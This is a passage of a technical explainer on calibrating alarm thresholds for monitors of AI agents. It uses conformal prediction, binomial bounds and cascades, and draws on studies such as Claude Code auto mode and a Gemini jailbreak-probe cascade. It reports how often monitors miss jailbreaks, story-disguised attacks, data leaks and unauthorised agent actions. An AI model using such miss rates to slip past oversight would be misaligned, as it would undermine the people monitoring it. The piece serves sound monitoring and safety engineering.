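| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

They also tried fixed limits on the false-positive rate, but found the results confusing because the limits created jumps. With a 1% limit, for example, a probe at 0.99% passes and a nearly identical one at 1.01% fails. Weights avoid these jumps but can be just as arbitrary, and Kramár and colleagues don't base theirs on how much harm an attack or a wrongly flagged request would do.

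Because the weights apply to error rates, the value they imply for catching an attack depends on the base rate. With weights of 50 and 5, lowering the threshold is worthwhile when recall rises by more than ten times as much as the false-positive rate. At one failure in 10,000 sessions, this is roughly equivalent to valuing a catch at 1,000 reviews, which is also the invented company's own ratio. Moving from the company's middle threshold to its low one raises recall by 20 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 1.9, so the weights narrowly favour the low threshold, as the cost rule does.

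The two rules can lead to different thresholds when the base rate changes. If failures were half as common, the cost rule would favour the middle threshold, but the weights would still favour the low one. An operator who used the Gemini weights for traffic with one attack in a million would be treating each catch as worth about 100,000 false alarms.

### When an alarm interrupts the model automatically

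So far a false alarm has cost only a review. If an alarm automatically tells the model to reconsider, a false one can ruin work that was going well. Suppose an interruption raises the chance of success by *G* when the model has made a mistake and lowers it by *D* when it hasn't. Interrupting helps on average only if the alarm's precision is above

*D* / (*G* + *D*).

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) estimated this break-even precision for four small open models solving maths problems. The models stated their confidence after every step, but these statements were almost useless as a monitor, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.56 after controlling for each step's position in the solution.

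Theron then cut solutions off at a chosen step, replaced the stated confidence with either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. In half of the tests, Theron also instructed the model to re-examine its work if its confidence in the solution so far was below 50%. With that instruction, replacing 95% with 10% at the step where Llama-3.1-8B had made its first error raised its success rate from 16.6% to 32.5%, while the same replacement at a sound step lowered it from 76.2% to 53.4%. Together, these changes give a break-even precision of 58.9%.

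| Model | Break-even precision without the instruction | Break-even precision with it |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters) | 44.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 81.4% |

The lowest figure is also the least certain, because it comes from only 25 solutions with errors and 18 sound ones, and the harm to the sound ones wasn't statistically significant. All eight figures are based on the assumptions that the alarm sounds only once, exactly at the first error, and that a rescued answer and a ruined one are equally important. If the mistake would delete a database and a false alarm would only spoil a routine task, a much lower precision would be enough. Even so, precision at the invented company's middle threshold is 6.5%, far below all eight figures, so an alarm that is well worth a $50 review could still be a bad trigger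 for automatic interruptions.

Vasudev and colleagues tested the effect of interrupting agents that search for information and carry out tasks. Their failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.94. When it gave a failure probability above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38% or 39% when the system undid actions, and to 35% or 37% when it added warnings. Another agent succeeded 70% of the time without interruptions and between 67% and 70% of the time with them.

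Under their rule, if interruptions rescue a share *r* of the tasks that would have failed and ruin a share *d* of those that would have succeeded, they help only when the agent's failure rate across all tasks is above *d*/(*r* + *d*). The rule uses this rate rather than the alarm's precision because *r* and *d* already include how often the alarm sounds.

They suggest estimating these numbers by running about 50 tasks with and without interruptions. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so interruptions would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of tasks. It failed 89%, and in the full test of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot's estimate of *d* was uncertain, though, because only about a tenth of the tasks succeeded without interruptions. For an agent that usually succeeds, *r* is harder to estimate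 because a small pilot will contain few failures.

### Failures that nobody can price

Some failures, such as an agent helping someone make a biological weapon, have no agreed price. If *B* is enormous, *c*/*B* is close to zero, and following the rule means reviewing everything. The invented company would need 25,000 hours of review a week, or 625 full-time reviewers.

Each threshold implies a range for how much money catching a failure saves, and that range can be calculated. The middle threshold is the best of the three only if catching a failure saves between $1,550 and $47,550. Managers who choose it while believing that a failure would cost millions are choosing it because of their review budget. They should say so, because the remedy for a limited review budget is more reviewers or a better monitor.

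Experts who can't agree on one figure may agree on a range. Flores and colleagues propose measures that average a model's performance over only the plausible range of costs. If the invented company's experts put the saving anywhere between $5,000 and $40,000, they don't need to agree on a figure, because the middle threshold is best throughout that range. If their range were $20,000 to $200,000, they would have to narrow it, because the best threshold changes within it.

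The loss from an error can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to refuse a card payment. If it approves the payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. If it refuses, it gains about $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses about $20 if it is legitimate, whatever the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

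An AI agent's permissions can affect the cut-off in the same way as the size of the payment. Suppose 200 of the invented company's weekly sessions can change a live customer database, and a failure there would cost $5 million. The cut-off for those sessions is 0.001%, a tenth of the company's average failure rate. If these sessions fail as often as the others, reviewers should read all 200, whatever the monitor's scores. That would take 50 hours a week.

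If a severe failure has never happened, the log has no cases from which to estimate its probability or the monitor's recall. The company could instead require a minimum recall on red-team examples of that failure and use its review budget to limit false alarms. That recall would apply only to attacks that resemble the red team's, so the company can't use it to calculate how many disasters the monitor would be expected to prevent.

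## Set the threshold so that false alarms stay within a limit

Suppose the invented company caps false alarms at 0.1% of harmless sessions, or about 100 a week. A simple way to meet the cap is to set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of the 20,000 harmless scores in the log, so that 20 of them lie above it. This gives the middle threshold, which is guaranteed to meet the cap only on the log. The false alarm rate on new sessions depends on which harmless sessions the log happens to contain, and it exceeds the cap for about half of the thresholds set this way.

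Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this by simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each and, for each, chose the lowest threshold that kept the false-positive rate in that data set at or below 5%. They knew the distributions behind the data, so they could calculate each threshold's true false-positive rate. Only about half of the thresholds had a true rate within the limit. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

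With a small calibration set, the actual false-positive rate can be far from the target. Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, tested a detector for watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals that a developer adds to a model's text. They took 1,000 responses without a watermark, used a random 200 to set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, and measured the actual rate on the other 800. Over 20 random splits, the rate averaged 4.84% but ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%. Recall averaged 78%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. An operator with only one set of 200 responses would not know which of these results they had.

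### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn scores into guarantees by using only their ranks. To apply it to an alarm, the company freezes its monitor and scores *n* harmless sessions that played no part in building it. For a new session with score *s*, it then calculates the conformal p-value,

*p* = (1 + number of logged harmless scores at or above *s*) / (*n* + 1),

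and raises an alarm if *p* is no higher than the limit, α.

An invented log of 19 harmless sessions has top scores of 0.91, 0.74 and 0.70, and the limit on false alarms is 10%. A new session scores 0.80. One logged score is at least that high, so *p* is 2/20, or 10%, and the alarm sounds. If the new session scored 0.72, two logged scores would be at least that high, so *p* would be 3/20, or 15%, and the alarm would stay silent. The threshold is therefore 0.74, the second-highest logged score.

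This works because a new harmless session that is exchangeable with the logged ones is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 2/20 chance of taking one of the top two. This holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the monitor. The limit on false alarms doesn't by itself determine how likely a flagged session is to be a failure, which also depends on recall and the base rate.

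With 19 harmless sessions, *p* can't go below 5%, so a limit of 1% would produce no alarms. A limit of α requires at least 1/α − 1 harmless sessions, which is 999 for 0.1% and 9,999 for 0.01%. The invented company has enough for both. At 0.1%, 19 logged harmless sessions can score above the threshold under the conformal rule, compared with 20 under the percentile method. At 0.01%, the conformal rule allows 1 instead of 2.

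Such a small correction can't remove the sampling error. The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the company might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this tells a company with one expensive data set very little about its own alarm. If the scores have no ties, the true false-positive rate for a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution,

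Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is α(*n* + 1) rounded down.

The guarantee limits only the mean of this distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the distribution's tail determines how often an operator gets an unlucky calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2), so the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points for 200 calibration cases and a 5% limit. Adding the sampling error from 800 test cases raises it to 1.7 points, close to the 1.82 in the watermark experiment, so the drift there was about what chance would produce.

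The relative spread is roughly 1/√(*n*α), so it depends on how many harmless cases the operator expects above the threshold. With 100 calibration cases and a 10% limit, the true rate has about a 5.5% chance of being above 15%. With 1,600 cases and the same limit, it has less than a 1% chance of being above 12%. But with 1,600 cases and a 1% limit, it has about a 3% chance of being above 1.5%.

A popular rule of thumb is therefore unsafe when the limit on false alarms is very low. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests using about 1,000 calibration points, because a 10% error target then typically gives an actual error rate between 8% and 12%. With 1,000 harmless cases and a 0.1% limit, the threshold is the highest score among those cases, and the true false-alarm rate has a 14% chance of being more than double the limit.

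### A bound for the log in hand

A stricter rule gives the company a stated confidence, such as 95%, that the threshold from its own log meets the limit. Suppose it puts the threshold at the *r*-th highest of *m* harmless scores. Somewhere there is a score, *c*, that exactly a share α of all harmless sessions exceed. The company doesn't know *c*, but it knows that each logged session had a chance α of scoring above it. The threshold is too low only if fewer than *r* logged scores are above *c*. If the sessions are independent, the number above *c* follows a binomial distribution, so

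chance of breaking the limit = Σ C(*m*, *j*) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = 0 to *r* − 1,

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* sessions from *m*. The company calculates this for each *r* and picks the largest *r* whose chance is at most δ, which is 5% for 95% confidence.

Tong and colleagues use this rule for Neyman-Pearson classification, which minimises one kind of error while keeping the other below a limit. Gao writes the same bound with a Beta distribution. With confidence 1 − δ, the true false-positive rate is at most the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(*r*, *m* − *r* + 1). Both versions give the same threshold.

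The table shows the choices for 100 independent harmless sessions and a 10% limit, assuming no ties.

| Threshold placed at | Logged scores above it | Average true false-positive rate | Chance that the true rate is above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th-highest score | 4 | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| 6th-highest score | 5 | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| 10th-highest score (conformal rule) | 9 | 9.9% | 45% |
| 11th-highest score (plain percentile) | 10 | 10.9% | 58% |

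To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate stays within the limit, the operator has to set the threshold at the fifth-highest score. Gao used that rank in an experiment with 100 harmless calibration cases, which gave an upper bound of 8.9% on the false alarm rate. On average, an alarm set this way raises only half the false alarms the limit allows, so it misses some failures that a lower threshold would catch. An operator who recalibrates many separate alarms and cares about their total workload may reasonably prefer the conformal rule, but one who is about to connect a single alarm to an automatic block has more reason to use the stricter threshold.

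The bound also needs a stronger assumption than conformal p-values, which require only that old and new sessions are exchangeable. Gao notes that the bound requires independent draws from one distribution. A hundred nearly identical sessions from one nightly job are much weaker evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. If sessions cluster like this, the company could keep one randomly chosen session per job or user and count only those towards *m*.

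The company also has to choose the limit before looking at the results. If it tries several limits and keeps the one that catches the most failures, the 95% no longer applies. Bates and colleagues developed adjusted p-values that hold for every limit at once. With 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%, so an alarm that would have met a 3% limit no longer does.

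### How many harmless sessions a limit needs

The safest threshold that the ranking offers is the highest harmless score, where *r* = 1. The formula then shrinks to (1 − α)ᵐ, the chance that none of the *m* logged sessions scored above *c*. Setting this to at most δ gives the minimum number of sessions:

*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, this is about 3/α, for the same reason that an audit with no failures in *n* reviews gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

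| Limit on the false-positive rate | Sessions needed for the conformal rule | Independent sessions needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

A lower confidence level requires fewer sessions. A 5% limit needs 45 sessions at 90% confidence. Tong and colleagues accidentally swap this figure with the 29 sessions needed for a 10% limit at 95% confidence. The minimum applies only to the harmless cases used to set the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the guarantee requires no minimum amount of data for training the classifier.

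These minimums are easy to overlook when each session produces many scores. One of Gao's experiments, with web-browsing agents, had only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration. That is too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold and the alarm never sounded. Gao did not report the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

The invented company has plenty of sessions to set its low threshold but too few to set its high one. The table assumes that the company's 20,000 harmless sessions are independent and that each threshold is exactly at the next harmless score down.

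| Threshold (invented data) | Limit | False alarms in the log | Chance that the true rate is above the limit | Most false alarms in the log that 95% confidence allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 400 | 51% | about 367 |
| Middle | 0.1% | 20 | 56% | 12 |
| High | 0.01% | 2 | 68% | none possible |

To certify a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%, the company would need to raise its middle threshold until only 12 logged harmless sessions scored above it. It should then expect about 65 false alarms a week, and it would catch between 16 and 28 of the 40 logged failures.

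The company cannot certify a false alarm rate of 0.01% at 95% confidence for any threshold taken from the log. Even if it set the threshold at the highest of the 20,000 harmless scores, there would be a 13.5% chance that the true rate was above that limit. The lowest rate it could certify at that threshold is 0.015%, or 15 false alarms a week. The high threshold has 2 false alarms in the log, so the company could certify only about 0.031% for it, or 31 a week, three times the number it had planned for.

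More data would solve this. About 63,000 harmless sessions would be enough to certify a false alarm rate of at most 0.01%, even with 2 false alarms among them, and the company's agents produce more than that in a week. Reviewers would have to read only the highest-scoring sessions, because the rest don't affect the threshold.

The same rule can set a minimum recall if the company ranks its failures instead. To be 95% confident of catching at least 80% of failures, the company needs a threshold that misses at most 3 of the 40 in its log, so the low threshold, which misses 4, doesn't qualify. A 90% minimum would allow no misses, and a 95% minimum would need at least 59 failures in the log. Tong and colleagues applied the method this way to forecasts of state-led mass killings, with 60 positive cases among 6,365 observations. Their best model could keep missed cases below about 20% with 90%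 confidence if the forecasters accepted a false-positive rate of up to 40%.

### Extrapolating past the highest scores

A company that can't wait for more data might try to predict the part of the score distribution that it has barely observed. Extreme-value models do this. For many distributions, the scores above a high enough level *u* follow roughly the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. If 2% of harmless sessions score above *u*, the model says that

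share scoring above *u* + *y* = 2% × (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the curve becomes 2% × e^(−*y*/σ).

The invented company could fit this curve to the 400 harmless sessions above its low threshold. If the best fit has ξ = 0, cutting the share of harmless sessions that trigger an alarm from 2% to 0.01%, a 200-fold reduction, requires a threshold 5.3σ above the low one. But if ξ is really 0.1, with the same σ, that threshold would produce about 28 false alarms a week instead of 10. With 400 sessions, a difference of 0.1 in ξ is about two standard errors, so the company could easily miss it.

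The curve may have the wrong shape, which is a worse risk than sampling error. Most of the 400 sessions might be ordinary work with odd wording, while the few with the highest scores are legitimate security tests, whose scores follow a different pattern. The curve's prediction can also fail because the monitor's scores have a maximum. If 0.02% of harmless sessions receive the maximum score, no threshold below it can bring the false-positive rate down to 0.01%. The company would have only a couple of sessions with which to detect either problem.

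Gao does not extrapolate and sets no threshold where the observed ranks can't support one. An extrapolated threshold might still be a reasonable stopgap for an alarm that only sends sessions to a reviewer, since the first weeks of use would show how many false alarms it causes, but it would be a poor basis for promising a 0.01% false-positive rate.

### Tests on monitors that score as they go

Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on their step-by-step monitors, with thresholds set from whole sequences. Their average guarantee comes from conformal risk control, which extends the conformal rule to other kinds of loss. The loss can be any number between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold rises, such as the share of a session's steps that raise a false alarm. The operator picks the lowest threshold for which

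(*n* × average loss in the log + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit.

The added 1 stands for a new session with the worst possible loss. Arunkumar and colleagues added the same imaginary record when they calibrated their machine-maintenance monitor. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the same threshold as the conformal p-value. Schirmer and colleagues based their guarantee with stated confidence on an upper confidence bound on the loss.

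The tests used solutions to maths problems by two models, Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and the much weaker Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. Both methods kept false alarms within the limits. The method with the average guarantee caught more wrong solutions, as its less cautious threshold would suggest. One version of *E-valuator*, which accumulates evidence over the steps, exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. In theory it controls false alarms at every step, but this assumes the score distributions are known, and in practice the method has to estimate them.

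An alarm could meet the false-alarm limit and still miss many failures. With a limit of about 30%, monitors that used a separate model to judge each step caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions. Monitors that used Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to collect, caught about half. In conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, monitors caught less than 80% of the harmful answers. On another set of harmful answers, a judge trained for that exact task caught close to 100%.

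Schirmer and colleagues also used the method to limit missed failures instead of false alarms. The misses stayed within the limit, but strict limits produced many false alarms. An operator can choose which of the two errors to keep within a guaranteed limit, and the rate of the other then depends on the quality of the scores.

### ConformalGuard and coarse scores

So far, no two cases have had the same score. But a language model that rates how suspicious each case is often uses only a few round numbers, so hundreds of harmless cases can share one score. ConformalGuard, the phishing filter that Bista and colleagues built, is a useful test of how such ties affect the threshold.

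The researchers collected 39,935 emails from four public sources and used three models as scorers. They trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on 26,202 of the emails. They only asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. BERT gave 1,176 different scores, Claude gave 11 and GPT-4o gave 10.

The study set two thresholds for each scorer, both aimed at a false-positive rate of 1%. The ordinary method set one on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, and the conformal rule set the other on 2,000 separate legitimate emails. The study then tested both thresholds on 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted emails. Most of the unwanted emails were ordinary spam, so this was only partly a test of phishing detection.

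| Scorer | False-positive rate, ordinary threshold | False-positive rate, conformal | Recall, ordinary threshold | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Probability calibration didn't help Claude and GPT-4o, the two coarse scorers. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave exactly the same results as the ordinary threshold, because neither method can separate emails that have the same score.

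The conformal correction probably explains little of Claude's improvement. With 2,000 emails and a 1% limit, it changes the number of logged emails allowed above the threshold from 20 to 19. Sampling error cannot easily explain a rate of 4.0% either, because at that rate the validation set would have had about 68 false alarms, when the limit allowed 17. The handling of ties is a more likely cause. If the ordinary method raised an alarm on emails that scored at the threshold as well as above it, it would have flagged a whole block of tied emails. The validation and test emails might also have differed in some other way.

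The safe rule is to sound the alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold. The conformal p-value has the same effect because it counts tied scores as ranking above the new one. Ties then make false alarms rarer than the limit requires, but they don't push them over it. A company that applied this rule to a plain percentile would probably get most of ConformalGuard's reduction in false alarms.

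No rule for setting a threshold can separate cases that the model gives the same score. Claude's conformal threshold was the same for limits of 1% and 5%, with a recall of 87.5% at both. Recall fell to 72.9% at a limit of 0.5% and to 4.0% at 0.1%. GPT-4o's threshold was the same for every limit tested from 0.1% to 1%, so raising the limit tenfold would not have increased recall.

Averaging repeated scores can fill in the gaps between scores. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o again with random sampling turned on, so that the same email could get different scores. Under the conformal rule, a single run gave 33 different scores and a recall of 28.5%. The mean of three runs gave 105 different scores and a recall of 73.2%, at almost the same false-positive rate of about 0.5%. That recall is also higher than the 56.4% achieved without random sampling, but using three runs triples the cost of scoring.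 The company has to average the same way during calibration and in use.

An easier method is to break ties at random. This raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0%, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw, so the same email could raise an alarm one day and not the next. That may be acceptable for choosing which sessions to sample for review, but it would be hard to defend to a user whose work the alarm had blocked.

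Bista and colleagues also varied the number of calibration emails for BERT. The average false-positive rate was 0.6% at every size, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 emails. Even with their full 2,000, the method guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most 1% on average. If no scores were tied, there would be about a 47% chance that the true rate exceeded 1%. To be 95% confident that it didn't, they would have had to allow 12 logged false alarms instead of 19.

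To estimate the effect on workload, they simulated an inbox in which 2% of emails were unwanted. With BERT, the conformal threshold reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails and raised precision from 71% to 78%. This saves 25 reviews, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 43. With Claude, the same calculation shows a larger saving but also a larger drop in the number of unwanted emails caught. False alarms fall from about 390 to 78, and catches fall from 188 to 175 out of 200.

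In all of these results, the calibration and test emails had the same mix of sources. Bista and colleagues also calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from the company Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a public spam-filtering collection. The false-positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the limit. With the two sources swapped, GPT-4o's rate was 1.7%. Claude's rate stayed below 1% in both directions.

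## Add a second threshold or a second check

A single threshold gives the same response to a session that barely passes it as to one that scores far above it. With two thresholds, *t*₁ and *t*₂, an operator can treat the doubtful sessions separately:

- If *s* ≤ *t*₁, clear the session.
- If *t*₁ < *s* < *t*₂, pass the session to a second check and use its answer.
- If *s* ≥ *t*₂, sound the alarm.

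The second check can be a larger model, a different kind of monitor or a person. It can be slow and expensive, because few sessions reach it. If the invented company used its low threshold as *t*₁ and its high one as *t*₂, it would clear about 98,000 sessions a week, sound the alarm for 14 and refer the other 1,995 to the second check. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade.

A cascade works only if the first score shows which cases are doubtful. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for grading students' work. A small language model output a confidence level with each decision, and a larger model from the same family handled the cases where confidence was lower. With Claude models, the cascade cost 76% less than using the large model every time. With Gemini models, the small model's confidence poorly predicted its mistakes, and the cascade's kappa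 was 0.026 lower than the large model's (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.042).

Which cases count as "doubtful" also has to depend on the base rate. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sends the cases nearest the median score to a second model and averages the two models' scores. That makes sense if about half the cases are positive. At the invented company, the median session is ordinary, harmless work and nine of the ten weekly failures score in the top 2%, so this rule would waste nearly all of the second checks.

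### Choose both thresholds together

Kramár and colleagues describe an efficient way to choose the two thresholds for their Gemini monitor. They start by sending every validation case to the expensive model, then remove calls from both ends of the list of cases sorted by score. Clearing the lowest-scoring cases without a call may add missed failures, and sounding the alarm for the highest-scoring ones may add false alarms. The two ends don't affect each other until they meet, so the operator can repeatedly choose whichever change adds the least error per call saved.

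Here is a separate invented example with 1,000 validation cases. The operator counts a missed failure as ten false alarms.

| Change (invented data) | Calls saved | Errors added | Added error per call, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the lowest 800 | 800 | none | 0 |
| Clear the next 100 | 100 | 1 missed failure | 0.1 |
| Clear the next 50 | 50 | 2 missed failures | 0.4 |
| Alarm on the highest 10 | 10 | none | 0 |
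| Alarm on the next 10 | 10 | 5 false alarms | 0.5 |
| Alarm on the next 30 | 30 | 27 false alarms | 0.9 |

If a call to the second model is as bad as 0.2 false alarms, the operator should clear 900 cases, sound the alarm for 10 and refer 90. If a call is as bad as 0.45 false alarms, the operator should clear 50 more and refer only 40. Kramár and colleagues also describe a simpler band that extends equally far on either side of one threshold, but it doesn't account for differences in how serious errors are at the two ends.

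An operator may have to switch at random between two pairs of thresholds to use exactly its budget. Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by repeating a request until the draw was favourable. Choosing the pair with the lowest error never requires random switching.

### Require both stages to agree

Without the upper threshold, the alarm sounds only if both stages flag the session. Let *R*₁ be the first stage's recall, and let *R*₂ be the share of failures *it passes on* that the second stage also flags. The chance that a failure gets through both stages is the chance that it passes the first, multiplied by the chance that it passes the second given that it passed the first:

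combined recall = *R*₁ × *R*₂.

The same reasoning for harmless sessions gives

combined false-positive rate = *F*₁ × *F*₂,

where *F*₂ is the share of the first stage's false alarms that the second stage also flags. Combined recall can't exceed *R*₁, because the second stage never sees the failures that the first one cleared. The first threshold should therefore be low.

Suppose the invented company uses its low threshold for the first stage, and the second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. Each week, 9 failures and 2,000 harmless sessions reach the second check, which keeps about 8 of the failures and 40 of the harmless sessions. The last row of the table adds the upper threshold back, assuming that the second check has the same error rates at every score.

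| Alarm (invented data) | Failures caught a week | False alarms a week | Recall | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold alone | 9 | 2,000 | 90% | 0.45% | 502 |
| Middle threshold alone | 7 | 100 | 70% | 6.5% | 27 |
| Low threshold, then second check | 8.1 | 40 | 81% | 17% | 12 |
| The same, with an immediate alarm above the high threshold | 8.5 | 50 | 85% | 15% | 15 |

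The two-stage alarm makes fewer errors of both kinds than the middle threshold and takes less than half as much of the reviewers' time. If a review costs $50 and a catch is worth $50,000, it is also better than the low threshold alone as long as each second check costs less than about $26. The immediate alarm saves only 14 second checks, so its main advantage is speed.

The evidence for the second check would still be limited, because the company could test it on only 36 failures and 400 false alarms from its log. If the check kept 32 of the failures and 8 of the false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for false alarms would run from about 17 to 78 a week. With the second check, the alarm would have caught 32 of the 40 logged failures, compared with 28 for the middle threshold, and that difference could be due to chance.

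### Why separately measured rates mislead

The formulas use the second stage's rates on the sessions it receives, but a supplier is more likely to report rates measured on all kinds of sessions. Suppose the company's second check flags 0.5% of randomly chosen harmless sessions. Multiplying that by the low threshold's 2% would predict 10 false alarms a week instead of 40. The real number is higher because harmless sessions flagged by one monitor, such as legitimate security tests, are more likely to be flagged by the other. If the low threshold had also flagged every harmless session that the second check flags, there would be 500 false alarms a week.

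Medical tests show how large this error can be. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives data on patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Among 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time, 111 the second time, and 63 both times. If the errors were independent, about 11 people would have tested positive both times. The second test was wrong for 49% of the people with a false positive on the first and 4% of the others.

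*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, adds the missing term to the formula:

combined rate = product of the separate rates + covariance.

The covariance measures how much more often the two tests flag the same cases than they would by chance. Healthy and diseased cases have separate covariances, so agreement between the tests can raise recall as well as false positives. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that researchers often assume tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers rarely report how their tests depend on one another.

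Dependence also makes a second monitor worse at finding failures that the first missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second has higher recall among cases the first flagged and lower recall among cases it cleared. A second monitor that catches 90% of failures overall may therefore catch far fewer of those that scored below the first threshold.

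### A two-stage check in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured results for a complete two-stage alarm. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode uses a classifier to approve or block its actions. Simple rules allow file reads and edits inside the project. For other actions, a language model first gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the model rereads the same material and reasons before deciding.

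| Error | Actions tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real internal actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user authorised, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These figures imply that the second stage kept about 5% of the false alarms, 89% of the real unauthorised actions and 96% of the synthetic leaks. The 17% is the least certain figure, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Asking the user could correct that kind of mistake, while reading the same transcript a second time may not.

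The rates are per action, so false alarms still add up. A session with 50 checked actions would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors were independent. Anthropic limits the damage by sending the agent the reason for the block and letting it try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

A person acting as the second check can miss more dangerous actions than a classifier does. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's actions, and one request in each session was secretly replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Both caught 137, so an alarm that required both to agree would have had a recall of only 13%.

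Anthropic used this result to justify a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. The testers saw the dangerous command among many routine ones, and those who had already seen at least 50 requests refused only about 5%. With the two-stage alarm, reviewers at the invented company would find a failure in about one in six of the sessions they check, compared with one in 223 with the low threshold alone. The higher rate might keep them more alert, which the company could test by planting failures.

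### The Gemini cascade

In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, a probe scores every request, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges those whose scores fall between two thresholds. The probe and the language model make different mistakes, so the cascade can do better than either alone.

| Error on test prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
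| Attacks that escalate over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

With the error weights described earlier, the probe's overall error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to Flash raised the error, because Flash was wrong on some that the probe got right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive model, gave worse results than Flash at every cost level.

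The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of requests that reached Flash at the lowest-error setting, with 8% in its opening chart and about 3% in an appendix. If those requests were of average length, sending 8% to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending everything, and sending 3% would cost about a thirty-third. The figure of a fiftieth may therefore refer to a different setting.

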